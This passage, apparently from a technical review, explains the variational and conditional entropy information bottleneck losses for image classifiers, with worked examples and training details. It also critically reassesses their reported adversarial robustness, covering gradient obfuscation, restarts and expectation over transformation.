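The bound is exact if the codes, taken over all images, follow r(z). Otherwise it overstates the information by the mismatch. Putting the two bounds together gives the VIB loss, which training minimises:

J = E[−log q(y|z)] + β E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))].

Both errors can only make H(Y) − J too small, so it never exceeds I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X). Lowering J therefore raises a lower bound on the objective. This bound applies to the training images, because the averages are taken over them. Alemi and colleagues found on MNIST that letting more information through the bottleneck raised I(Z;Y) on the training set but not necessarily on the test set.

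The reported information figures come from this upper bound. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the bound is about 45 bits per image at β = 0.01 and over 10,000 bits at β = 0. The true values may be lower, because the bound includes the mismatch between p(z) and r(z).

The loss has changed little since 2016. *Hyper-VIB* (2025), which applies it to communication between devices, keeps the standard Gaussian as r(z), and *Exploring the Trade-Off in the Variational Information Bottleneck for Regression* notes that using a fixed distribution is the usual practice. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) changes the label term. VIB drops H(Y), but the new loss replaces it with the decoder's conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the decoder's predictions are. This entropy depends on the weights, so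 it affects training by favouring less confident predictions when cross-entropy is equal.

The variational autoencoder, which is the β-VAE with β = 1, minimises an unsupervised version of the VIB loss. Matthew Chalk and colleagues independently derived the same bound as VIB for sparse coding. Achille and Soatto developed information dropout, a regularisation method that also produces a noisy, penalised representation, at about the same time as VIB. Ordinary dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, and information dropout uses the IB objective to motivate a variation on this noise.

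### Means, standard deviations and a sampled code

For a bottleneck layer with K dimensions, the encoder outputs 2K numbers for each image. The first K are means μ₁, …, μ_K. The other K become standard deviations σ₁, …, σ_K after a transformation that makes them positive. The layer then draws the image's code from the Gaussian with these means and standard deviations.

For MNIST, Alemi and colleagues used a bottleneck with K = 256 dimensions. The 784 pixels passed through two layers of 1,024 units and then a linear layer with 512 outputs. The decoder was a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns ten scores into probabilities. For a two-dimensional bottleneck, they used an encoder that output a full covariance matrix, so the noise in the two dimensions could be correlated.

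Drawing a random code raises a difficulty for training, because one cannot differentiate the result of a random draw with respect to μ and σ. The reparameterisation trick moves the randomness outside the network. Draw ε from a standard Gaussian and compute

z = μ + σ · ε,

separately in each dimension. For a given ε this is ordinary arithmetic. Raising μ by 0.1 raises z by 0.1, and raising σ by 0.1 raises z by 0.1 times ε. Backpropagation can now pass through the layer as it does through any other. One draw per image is enough, since it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. Another estimator, the score-function method, works for distributions that do not allow this trick, but its gradients have high variance, as Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, points out.

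With a standard Gaussian as r(z), the penalty has a closed form:

KL = ½ Σₖ (μₖ² + σₖ² − 1 − ln σₖ²).

If the encoder outputs means (1, −2) and standard deviations (0.5, 1) for an image, the first dimension contributes ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82 nats to the KL term, and the second contributes ½(4 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 2 nats. The total is 2.82 nats, or 4.07 bits, which adds 0.028 to the loss at β = 0.01. If the sampled noise is ε = (0.6, −1.2), the decoder receives z = (1.3, −3.2).

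The derivative of the penalty is μ with respect to a mean and σ − 1/σ with respect to a standard deviation, so the penalty pushes means towards 0 and standard deviations towards 1. A dimension that reaches these values for every image adds nothing to the penalty and carries no information. The network can therefore switch off unneeded dimensions, so K = 256 does not by itself fix the capacity of the bottleneck. Halving an already small σ adds almost exactly one bit to the penalty, because the code then locates the mean twice as precisely.

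Without the penalty, little in the training objective preserves the noise. Alemi and colleagues observed that the standard deviations shrink towards zero as β approaches zero, making the network nearly deterministic.

### Predicting from samples or from the mean

A trained VIB model can classify an image in either of the two modes already described. Stochastic mode averages the decoder's probabilities over S sampled codes:

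p(y|x) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ q(y|zₛ).

Alemi and colleagues used S = 12 only because 12 samples were enough to get the full benefit of averaging. Mean mode sets every σ to zero.

The two modes give different probabilities because the softmax is not linear. For example, with two classes, suppose the score has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and positive values favour the first class. The mean alone gives the first class a probability of 88%. Averaging the probabilities from many noisy scores gives 77.5%, since the noise sometimes turns the score negative. The predicted class is the same here, but it can differ when there are more than two classes.

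How much averaging matters depends on how strongly the codes overlap. With a two-dimensional bottleneck on MNIST, Alemi and colleagues measured these error rates:

| β | One sample | Average of 12 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.24% | 3.18% |
| 0.1 | 4.32% | 3.44% |
| 1 | 62.81% | 33.82% |

A single draw does almost as well as twelve at β = 0.001, where the noise is small, but it is usually wrong at β = 1 because the classes overlap so much. They attacked the averaged prediction because averaging also gives an attacker a steadier gradient and stops an attack from succeeding through one unlucky draw. They report that switching to mean mode made no noticeable difference to their results.

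### From VIB to CEB

The VIB penalty applies to everything Z contains about the image, including what it contains about the label. The objective thus rewards and penalises some of the same information. CEB, which Fischer introduced, separates the two parts. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to split what Z carries about the image and the label together:

I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y).

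The encoder sees only X, so once X is known, Z has nothing to add about Y. I(Z;Y|X) is therefore zero, and

I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y).

The last term, the residual information, is the information Z carries about the image beyond its label. If a code for MNIST carries 8 bits about the image and 3.3 of them concern the digit, the remaining 4.7 bits describe things like slant and stroke thickness.

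Substituting this into the IB objective gives

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X) = (1 − β) I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X|Y).

For β below 1, dividing by 1 − β does not change which Z is best, so one may equally maximise

I(Z;Y) − [β/(1 − β)] I(Z;X|Y).

Fischer and Alemi set β = 1/(1 + e^ρ), where ρ can take any value and β stays between 0 and 1. Then 1 − β = e^ρ/(1 + e^ρ), so the weight in the CEB objective, β/(1 − β), equals e^(−ρ).

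| ρ | β | Weight on the residual information, e^(−ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.731 | 2.718 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

By the same formula, β = 0.001 corresponds to ρ ≈ 6.9. Fischer puts β on the label term, as Tishby and colleagues did, so Fischer's β is the inverse of the β used here. Fischer's definition of ρ, log(β − 1), therefore agrees with this formula.

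Fischer argues that if each image has exactly one correct label, a sufficiently powerful model trained at ρ = 0 should keep all the information about the label and nothing else, so that I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y). One can check this with the residual information, which should be zero. The target for I(X;Z) depends on the data set and is often not known in advance. For Fashion-MNIST, which has ten equally frequent classes of clothing, it is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. Fischer trained VIB and CEB models on these images and tracked a lower bound on I(X;Z) during training. At ρ = 0, the bound converged to 2.3 nats for both kinds of model.

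### Why a marginal for each class gives a tighter bound

CEB needs an upper bound on I(Z;X|Y), which it obtains in the same way as VIB. The unknown distribution is now p(z|y), the distribution of codes within one class. A learned distribution q(z|y) replaces it:

I(Z;X|Y) ≤ E[log p(z|x) − log q(z|y)].

The bound is too high by the average KL divergence between p(z|y) and q(z|y). With a single marginal r(z) for all classes, it would be too high by KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)) plus I(Z;Y), and the I(Z;Y) term would remain even if r(z) matched the overall distribution of codes perfectly. A marginal conditioned on the class can account for the differences between classes, so the bound does not count them as residual information.

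The standard Gaussian in VIB makes the contrast larger. Suppose two classes are equally likely, the code is one-dimensional, and the encoder gives every image of one class the mean 3 and every image of the other the mean −3, always with σ = 1. Z then contains nothing about an image beyond its class, so I(Z;X) is at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The VIB penalty is ½ · 3² = 4.5 nats. VIB can reduce this by shrinking the whole code, but even at the best scale, with means of ±0.95 and σ = 0.32, the penalty is 1.15 nats. CEB can learn the class means 3 and −3, which makes its penalty zero. VIB would pull the two clusters towards each other although neither holds any superfluous information.

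Fischer and Alemi describe CEB as a tighter approximation to the IB objective than VIB. On Fashion-MNIST, Fischer found CEB more accurate than VIB at every ρ and attributed the difference to the tighter bound. VIB's marginal in that experiment was a learned mixture of 240 Gaussians rather than a single Gaussian.

A later analysis weakens this explanation. Geiger and Fischer (2020), in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional*, show that in the most general setting neither bound is always tighter than the other. One is always tighter only if the encoders, decoders and marginals that training can search over are restricted. They suggest that the CEB loss may be easier to optimise, or may be a good loss for reasons unrelated to the information bottleneck.

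### Adding CEB to an existing network

Fischer and Alemi designed their version to require few changes to a standard classifier. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, the last hidden layer outputs 2,048 numbers and a linear layer turns them into 1,000 class scores. The CEB version treats the 2,048 numbers as the mean code f(x) and, during training, passes z = f(x) + ε to the linear layer. The noise ε always has variance 1, so the encoder does not output standard deviations.

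The marginal q(z|y) for each class is a Gaussian with variance 1 and a learned mean μ_y. The code stores the means as a linear layer that takes the label as input. For 1,000 classes this adds about two million parameters. The loss for one image is

−log q(y|z) + (e^(−ρ)/2) (f(x) − μ_y) · (f(x) − μ_y + 2ε).

The second term uses the same noisy sample that the decoder receives to estimate the KL divergence. Its average over the noise is e^(−ρ) times half the squared distance between f(x) and μ_y. A single estimate can be far from this average and even negative. For example, if f(x) and μ_y differ by 1 in one dimension and ε = −1, the estimate before weighting by e^(−ρ) is −0.5 nats instead of the true 0.5.

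The class means are not penalised directly, and each settles at the average code of its class. Unlike the VIB penalty, this penalty does not depend on where the classes lie relative to the origin or to one another. The network can therefore move whole classes further apart without increasing the penalty, which makes them easier to tell apart despite the fixed noise.

At test time, the noise and the class means are both removed. This leaves an ordinary ResNet-50 with different weights, and it runs as fast as before. The network is also deterministic again, so the compression measured during training applies to a noisy code that the deployed classifier doesn't use.

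### The consistent classifier

CEB learns two descriptions of how codes relate to labels. The decoder gives q(y|z), and the class marginals give q(z|y). The two can disagree, so that the decoder assigns a region of codes to one class although another class has a higher density there. The consistent classifier avoids this by computing the label probabilities from the marginals with Bayes' rule:

q(y|z) = q(z|y) p(y) / Σ_y′ q(z|y′) p(y′).

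If the classes are equally frequent and the Gaussians have variance 1, each class gets the score −½‖z − μ_y‖², and the model predicts the class whose mean is nearest to z. Expanding the square and dropping −½‖z‖², which is the same for every class, leaves μ_y · z − ½‖μ_y‖². The consistent classifier is still a linear layer, but its weights are the class means instead of free parameters.

If VIB uses this decoder and takes the mixture Σ_y p(y) q(z|y) as its marginal r(z), its loss equals the CEB loss multiplied by 1 − β, up to an additive constant. The losses can then differ only if a model uses another marginal, such as a single Gaussian, or learns its decoder separately. Fischer derives the same matching condition for ρ = 0, and expects VIB to have trouble meeting it because VIB's marginal receives information about the labels only through the encoder.

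Fischer trained the CIFAR-10 models in the same paper with a variant called CatGen. For each code, the model uses a softmax over the current batch to pick out the matching example, instead of comparing the code with every possible label. At test time, these models used the consistent classifier.

### The training procedure

Training a VIB or CEB model follows the usual loop for a classifier, with a sampling step and a penalty added:

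1. Choose the final β or ρ. Start with a much weaker penalty, which means a β near 0 or a large ρ.
2. Run a batch of training images through the encoder to obtain the means, and for VIB also the standard deviations.
3. Draw fresh noise for each image and compute the code z.
4. Run the decoder on z and compute the cross-entropy with the correct labels.
5. Compute the KL penalty, against r(z) for VIB or against the marginal of the image's own class for CEB.
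6. Multiply the penalty by the current β or e^(−ρ), add it to the cross-entropy and average over the batch.
7. Backpropagate and update the encoder and the decoder, and for CEB also the class means.
8. Tighten β or ρ according to a schedule until it reaches its final value, then continue training there.

The gradual tightening matters because an untrained decoder cannot yet use the code. Under a strong penalty, the quickest way to lower the loss is then to give every image the same code, and a model that does this may never start to learn. Fischer and Alemi call their schedule a jump-start and report that it makes models with a low ρ much easier to train, apparently without harming the final result.

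On CIFAR-10, training began at ρ = 100, where e^(−ρ) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and the penalty has no effect. ρ fell to 10 over two epochs (passes through the training set). Once training had passed a threshold of 20%, ρ fell to its final value over one more epoch. The whole run lasted 1,500 epochs. On ImageNet, with 8,192 images per batch, ρ fell from 100 to its final value over the first 12,000 steps, before the first cut in the learning rate.

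The published ImageNet code interpolates the weight e^(−ρ) linearly, not ρ itself. For a final ρ of 3, the weight halfway through the schedule is 0.025, half its final value, which corresponds to ρ ≈ 3.7. If ρ itself fell linearly from 100 to 3, it would be 51.5 at the halfway point, with a weight of about 4 × 10⁻²³. Almost all of the tightening would then happen in the last few per cent of the schedule, which would defeat the schedule's purpose.

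Alemi and colleagues kept β fixed within each run and made the start of training easier on MNIST by keeping the initial noise small. They computed each standard deviation as σ = ln(1 + e^(a−5)), where a is the encoder's raw output. At a = 0 this gives σ ≈ 0.007, so the first codes are almost noiseless. Even with all means at zero, the penalty for such precise codes is about 4.5 nats per dimension, or 1,150 nats over 256 dimensions. At β = 0.001, this adds only about 1.2 to the loss, compared with a cross-entropy of 2.3 for guessing among ten digits. The decoder can therefore learn from nearly clean codes while the penalty gradually increases the noise. On ImageNet, they instead chose an offset that started the standard deviations near 1.

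The remaining settings were conventional. Alemi and colleagues trained for 200 epochs using the Adam optimiser with an initial learning rate of 0.0001. They used no other regularisation and tested the model with a running average of its weights. Fischer and Alemi used Adam on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.001. They removed all batch normalisation, a common rescaling of activations, because their small CIFAR-10 models had been less robust with it.

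Researchers still choose the final β or ρ by trial. Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CIFAR-10 models with ρ from −1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and ten models for most ImageNet configurations with ρ from 1 to 10. They found that values slightly above 0 tend to work best for networks of modest size, and that the best ρ moves closer to 0 as networks grow. For each ImageNet configuration, they highlighted the model with the highest clean accuracy, without considering its performance under attack, and broke ties by taking the lower ρ.

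## What robustness did the first bottleneck models report?

The reputation of bottlenecks as a defence against adversarial attack comes mainly from two Google studies, the VIB paper of 2016 and the CEB paper of 2020. Neither trained its bottleneck models on adversarial examples. In the first version of the VIB paper, Alemi and colleagues tested one kind of attack, on MNIST, and listed tests on real images as future work. They added the FGSM attack and an ImageNet experiment in a later version.

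### VIB on MNIST

Alemi and colleagues compared a deterministic network, the same network trained with dropout, and VIB networks with β between 0 and 10⁻². All classified more than 98.4% of clean images correctly, so differences in clean accuracy cannot explain the differences under attack.

"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" first describes trying to turn ten zeros from the MNIST test set into ones with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works. The test used zeros and ones because these digits look least alike, so a network that confuses them after a barely visible change has probably not learned what people see in a digit. Small changes fooled the deterministic network. Against VIB networks with a reasonably large β, the attack often ran out of iterations, and when it succeeded it needed larger changes. As β grew, the successful attacks changed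 fewer pixels, but by larger amounts.

The failed attacks are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed size limit, and a large enough change can turn any image of a zero into a genuine image of a one. A successful change almost certainly exists, so a failure shows only that the search did not find it. Alemi and colleagues used the same iteration limit and maximum for the constant c as Carlini and Wagner. With those settings, the attack had always succeeded against ordinary networks, but nobody had shown that they were enough for a network with a noisy layer.

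A second test used the first 1,000 test images, with three models for each β and three attacks on each model. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the deterministic and dropout networks scored 0%, whether the attacker wanted a particular wrong label or any wrong label. The VIB networks scored well above 0% across a wide range of β.

The VIB networks were surprisingly robust even as β approached zero and the penalty on information disappeared, which fits poorly with the compression argument. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the form of the network. A Gaussian code followed by a softmax behaves approximately like a quadratic function of the code's mean and spread, and earlier theoretical work had proved that quadratic classifiers can be more robust than linear ones. If this explanation is right, some of the robustness came from the noisy layer itself, and compression added to it.

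The FGSM tests used limits ε from 0.35 to 0.5. The deterministic network kept about 5% accuracy at the smaller limit and 1% at the larger one, and the dropout network kept about 16% and 5%. VIB did better than both, and its advantage grew with β. However, the plots show this advantage as a ratio to the baseline's accuracy, which makes it look large when the baseline is close to zero. At ε = 0.5, a network ten times as accurate as the deterministic one would score 10%, the same as guessing. The pixel values were also scaled to run from −1 to 1. If ε refers to that scale, 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

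### VIB on ImageNet

Alemi and colleagues trained only the last part of their ImageNet model with a bottleneck. They took Inception-ResNet-v2, a published network already trained on ImageNet, and left its weights unchanged, so the compression penalty had no influence on the convolutional layers that process the pixels. They ran the training images through this network, stored the 1,536 numbers that its penultimate layer produced for each image, and whitened them (transformed them to be uncorrelated and have equal variance). They then trained a small network on these numbers, with two layers of 1,024 units, a noisy layer of 1,024 dimensions and a linear decoder.

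Alemi and colleagues again used the Carlini–Wagner attack, aiming to make the model label every picture "soccer ball". They applied it to the 30 images among the first 40 in the validation set that the VIB model classified correctly. They attacked only one VIB setting, β = 0.01, which had given the best accuracy on clean images. For comparison, they also attacked the original network and a deterministic version of the small network on the same stored features.

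| Network | Attacks that reached "soccer ball" | Average L2 size | Average L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, on stored features | 100% | 6.45 | 0.18 |
| Original Inception-ResNet-v2 | 100% | 14.43 | 0.44 |
| VIB, β = 0.01 | 56.7% | 43.27 | 0.92 |

The L2 change needed to fool the VIB model was 6.7 times as large as for the deterministic version. It was only 3.0 times as large as for the original network, because the deterministic version was more fragile than the network it was built on. The changes to the images were often visible for the VIB model but hardly noticeable for the other two networks.

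The attack missed its target on 13 of the 30 images, so Alemi and colleagues describe the model as resisting about 43.3% of the attacks. But according to the caption of the figure showing those 13 images, every attack still changed the model's prediction, so robust accuracy on them was zero. In a footnote, the paper describes the result slightly more cautiously, stating that the attacks "often" caused an error and calling the robustness "partial". The attacker has more trouble choosing the wrong label but can still cause one. The experiment also provides little evidence about ImageNet as a whole, because it used only 30 images and a single target class.

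### CEB on small images

Fischer compared VIB, CEB and deterministic networks on Fashion-MNIST, training 60 models that differed only in the objective and in ρ. He used PGD attacks to try to make the models classify each image as trousers, the most distinctive class. He counted only that outcome as a success, so an attack that made a model classify a shirt as a coat counted as a failure. CEB was more robust than VIB at every ρ, and both became more robust as ρ fell. Lowering ρ from 0 to −1 added little robustness and greatly reduced clean accuracy. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 100% of the time against the deterministic model, 55.2% against VIB at ρ = 4, and 35.8% against both VIB and CEB at ρ = 0.

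Fischer and Alemi made the bolder claim, based on CIFAR-10 experiments, that a bottleneck could beat adversarial training. They trained 25 CEB models with different values of ρ, all using the same 28-layer Wide ResNet architecture with ten times the usual number of channels and no batch normalisation. The 17 models with ρ of at least 1 learned, but the other eight collapsed to chance accuracy, which Fischer and Alemi attributed to too little capacity for such strong compression.

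Fischer and Alemi compared these models with a deterministic network, which also lacked batch normalisation, and with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The attacks used 20 PGD steps. The L∞ limit was 8/255, the same as in the Mądry network's training. Fischer and Alemi chose the L2 limit so that the L2 attacks would be about as hard for that network as the L∞ attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L∞ | Accuracy under L2 |
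|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 94.4% | 8% | 66% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3% | about 46% | 45.7% |
| CEB, ρ from 1 to 5 | 93.9–95.1% | above the adversarially trained network for many ρ | over 80% for the more robust models |

Robustness to both attacks generally rose as ρ fell. Fischer and Alemi also varied the perturbation size for four of the CEB models. Those with ρ of 4 or less were more robust than the adversarially trained network at most sizes. At larger L2 perturbations, the model with ρ = 5 was less robust than even the deterministic network, and Fischer and Alemi suspected that it was not compressed enough.

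They took the L2 column as evidence that adversarial training protects only against the attack used in training. However, the deterministic network's 66% is hard to accept at face value, because it had no defence yet scored 20 points higher than a network built to resist attack. Another explanation is that PGD attacked it poorly. Training for 1,500 epochs could have made its predictions so confident that the gradients nearly vanished, a problem Croce and Hein later demonstrated on another defence. If so, the CEB models could have benefited in the same way, since they had the same architecture and training schedule.

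The results also depended heavily on leaving out batch normalisation. With it, CEB models of the same architecture rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the L∞ attack, chance level for ten classes, although lower values of ρ still did better. Compression alone therefore did not produce the high L∞ scores. The deterministic network with batch normalisation scored 97.3% on clean images, 0% under L∞ and 73% under L2. Removing batch normalisation lowered its clean accuracy by about three points.

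### CEB on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Fischer and Alemi trained 86 models based on ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-152. Six were ordinary networks trained with cross-entropy, and 80 were CEB models, 20 of them with the consistent classifier. Some had double-width layers, and most used AutoAugment, which enlarges the training data with automatically chosen image transformations.

The attack was a random-target version of PGD. For each image, the attacker draws a wrong class at random, then takes ten PGD steps that make this class more likely. The L∞ limit was 16/255, with steps of 2/255. The L2 limit was chosen, without looking at the CEB models, to reduce the ordinary ResNet-50 to about the same accuracy as the L∞ attack did. Random targets make the attacker's task harder because the target may look nothing like the image, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the prediction from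 one breed of dog to a similar breed.

The table gives accuracy under attack for the ordinary networks and for the standard-decoder CEB models with the highest clean accuracy.

| Network | ρ of the CEB model | L2, ordinary | L2, CEB | L∞, ordinary | L∞, CEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no AutoAugment | 4 | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 6 | 0.3% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-50, double width | 3 | 0.2% | 15.5% | 0.6% | 6.8% |
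| ResNet-152, no AutoAugment | 3 | 0.6% | 29.1% | 0.6% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 3 | 0.8% | 30.9% | 0.6% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152, double width | 2 | 0.9% | 32.0% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

For the first network, accuracy under L2 rose 66-fold, but the model still misclassified about four images in five. In the last row, CEB cut the error under L∞ from 99.3% to 79.3%. The gains were larger for the deeper networks, so Fischer and Alemi expected still larger models to bring further improvement. The consistent classifier made little difference here and was slightly less robust than the standard decoder in both double-width networks.

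AutoAugment seemed to harm the robustness of ResNet-50. The choice of ρ may explain part of this, because the penalty weight e^(−ρ) is about seven times smaller at ρ = 6 than at ρ = 4. It cannot explain all of it, because the double-width ResNet-50 had a stronger penalty (ρ = 3) and was still less robust than the ordinary-width model without AutoAugment.

The ImageNet comparison did not include an adversarially trained model. Fischer and Alemi mention a published one that resisted targeted PGD well and had 62.32% clean accuracy, but they did not run their attacks on it. Their claim that bottleneck models beat adversarial training therefore rests on the CIFAR-10 results.

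### Conclusions and missing controls

Fischer and Alemi concluded that CEB is a simple way to make image classifiers more robust without making them less accurate on clean images than the deterministic baseline. They also reported gains on corrupted images and in calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a separate paper, Fischer was more cautious about the reason and treated the link between compression and adversarial robustness as a hypothesis to test, and neither paper claimed to guarantee robustness.

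Fischer and Alemi's evidence that their CEB models could resist an attacker came almost entirely from PGD with one set of step sizes. A year earlier, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had recommended testing defences with a diverse set of attacks, including at least one that uses no gradients, and checking that doubling the number of iterations does not produce more successes. Fischer and Alemi reported neither, and they reported no random restarts or alternative loss such as the difference between logits. On CIFAR-10, they set the step size to 4/3 of ε divided by the number of steps, so all 20 steps together could move a pixel by at most 4/3 of ε, which left little room for steps in the wrong direction.

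The lack of restarts was not unusual. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) notes that restarts were not yet standard, although attacks with many steps were. For its own adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, 100 steps without restarts lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who added 1,000 restarts measured 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. The paper also states that some other models "completely break" under 100 steps. Fischer and Alemi used 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet.

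Fischer ran one check for gradient masking, also called gradient obfuscation. He trained larger Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacked the best model at ρ = 0 with seven PGD steps. This model had 97.51% clean accuracy. Under attack, it beat the adversarially trained network at every L2 perturbation size tested, and at every L∞ size except those between 2/255 and 7/255. He then created adversarial examples on two other networks, the adversarially trained one and a CEB model with ρ = 5, and tested them on the ρ = 0 model. These examples did less damage than the direct attack, so Fischer concluded that the model was not masking its gradients.

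That conclusion goes too far. If transferred examples had done more damage than the direct attack, they would have shown that the model's gradients were misleading. The direct attack did more damage, as expected with sound gradients, but this can also happen with misleading ones, because examples made on one network often fail on another, as the transfer tests of Mądry and colleagues showed. One of Fischer's two source networks was also a bottleneck model, so its gradients could have had the same defect. Korshunova, Alemi and colleagues later found evidence of gradient obfuscation in such models and concluded that earlier work had overestimated their robustness.

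## Do the reported gains survive stronger attacks?

Most of the reported gains do not survive stronger attacks. When Korshunova and colleagues attacked bottleneck models with more restarts, more steps and better loss functions, accuracy fell to zero for VIB on MNIST and to 15.8% for the best CEB model on CIFAR-10. Alexander Alemi co-wrote the VIB and CEB papers as well as this re-test.

### Warning signs of gradient obfuscation

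Under gradient obfuscation, the gradient may be zero or point the wrong way, and in a model with a noisy layer it may change from one noise sample to the next. Korshunova and colleagues criticise earlier bottleneck studies for not investigating this, even though Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had warned in 2018 that obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) recommends checks that are quick to run. Each compares two results that should fall in a known order if the attack works.

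PGD, which takes many steps, should do at least as much damage as FGSM, which takes one, because it searches the same set of images more thoroughly. If PGD does less damage, its search has failed. Accuracy against FGSM alone is weak evidence of robustness. In *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 86.3% of FGSM examples, slightly more than the 85.5% of clean images, but only 23.4% of examples made with 20 PGD steps.

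An attacker with white-box access should do at least as well as one who has to use another network's gradients. If the perturbation limit is loose enough for the attacker to erase the image, accuracy should drop to chance or below.

Restarts are a further check. Suppose each PGD run has a 5% chance of finding an adversarial example for each image. One run leaves 95% of images correctly classified, 20 runs leave 36%, and 100 runs leave 0.6%. If accuracy keeps falling as restarts increase, adversarial examples exist but the gradients rarely lead to them, and the accuracy after one run mostly reflects the chance of that run missing them.

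A model that passes all these checks may still have obfuscated gradients, because every attack in the comparison may fail for the same reason.

### How a bottleneck flattens the loss surface

The compression penalty rewards an encoder that gives all images of a class nearly the same code. Such an encoder is almost constant around each training image and has to change abruptly somewhere between classes. The loss, as a function of the pixels, therefore has flat regions with steep changes at their edges. An attacker who starts in the middle of a flat region gets a gradient close to zero, which doesn't indicate how near the edge is.

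The decoder can make this worse. CEB's penalty does not limit the distance between classes, so training can move their means far apart. Suppose two class means are 15 units apart and the decoder applies Bayes' rule to the two Gaussians. An image whose code lies at its own class mean then has log-odds of ½ · 15² = 112.5 nats in favour of the correct class, and the other class gets a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁹. Single-precision arithmetic, which most networks use, rounds this to zero, so the computed cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not move. At a distance of 5, the probability would be about 4 × 10⁻⁶ and the gradient would be usable. VIB's penalty does discourage large distances, but nothing in its loss limits the decoder's weights, which can turn a small difference between codes into a large difference between scores.

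Korshunova and colleagues plotted the loss surface of their best CEB model around four test images. One axis of each plot runs towards the worst adversarial example that PGD found, and the other in a random direction. They describe the surfaces as flat, and strikingly different from the smooth slopes around images in adversarially trained networks. They think the flatness explains why attacks on the cross-entropy loss do badly. The plots also led them to think the model might resist perturbations much smaller than 8/255. Two-dimensional slices through a 3,072-dimensional space cannot prove any of this, but they are consistent with the attack results.

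### Averaging gradients over the noise

If a model keeps its noisy layer at test time, its gradient changes with each noise draw. To account for this, an attacker can draw many noise samples at every PGD step, compute a gradient for each, and follow the mean. This method is called expectation over transformation (EoT).

Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1 and the gradients from single draws of the noise scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the correct sign 54% of the time, the mean of 20 draws 67%, and the mean of 100 draws 84%. Croce and Hein used 20 draws for random models, which may be too few when the noise is large.

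Noise also makes it harder to tell when an attack has succeeded. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which studies a defence that cleans each image with a random generative process, found that AutoAttack's version for random models accepts an altered image after a single wrong answer. An image that fools the model on only 10% of draws has an 88% chance of producing at least one wrong answer in 20 checks, so the attack can easily accept a weak example. The paper's fix is to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. This lowered the measured robust accuracy by up to 10 points, bringing it close to the result of 20-step PGD with averaged gradients.

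A defence that scores well under AutoAttack can still fail against a stronger attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a defence that combines several predictions from a multi-resolution network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under the AutoAttack evaluation that its developers had used, but fell to about 11% under an attack with up to 400 PGD steps, up to 100 noise samples per gradient and a different loss. An information bottleneck with a noisy layer presents an attacker with some of the same difficulties, although the defence tested here is not an information bottleneck.

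### The re-test on MNIST

Korshunova and colleagues based their MNIST experiment on the original VIB code and kept its 256-dimensional bottleneck. They trained ten models with different random seeds for each β and compared these with deterministic networks of the same overall structure. Clean accuracy was between 98.2% and 98.9% for every model.

Under FGSM, the VIB models were again much more accurate than the deterministic ones. Robust accuracy peaked at β = 0.01, whereas the original study by Alemi and colleagues had found the peak at 0.1. Mean mode and stochastic mode gave different results, although the original study had found no noticeable difference between them.

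At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey. The VIB models still scored above the chance accuracy of 10% under FGSM, so FGSM was failing to find perturbations that anyone could construct without a gradient.

Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD on MNIST models with β = 0.01, at the smaller limit of ε = 0.2. Each run had 40 steps of 0.01, enough to move a pixel across its full allowed range. As they added restarts, robust accuracy fell to zero. At ε = 0.1, enough restarts made the VIB models less robust than the undefended deterministic baseline.

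### The re-test on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, the encoder was an 18-layer residual network followed by the fully connected layers from the MNIST model. Korshunova and colleagues trained VIB, CEB and deterministic versions for 1,000 epochs, again with ten seeds per setting. They excluded runs that collapsed to chance accuracy, which happened mainly under the strongest compression (ρ = 1 for CEB and β = 0.1 for VIB). All the remaining models had clean accuracy above 90%.

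They began with PGD at 20 steps of 0.007 and a single start, as Mądry and colleagues had. Some of the deterministic networks, which had no defence, scored higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their adversarially trained network. Small steps cannot explain the attack's failure, because the 20 steps together can move a pixel by about 4.5 times the limit of 8/255, compared with 4/3 of the limit in Fischer and Alemi's test.

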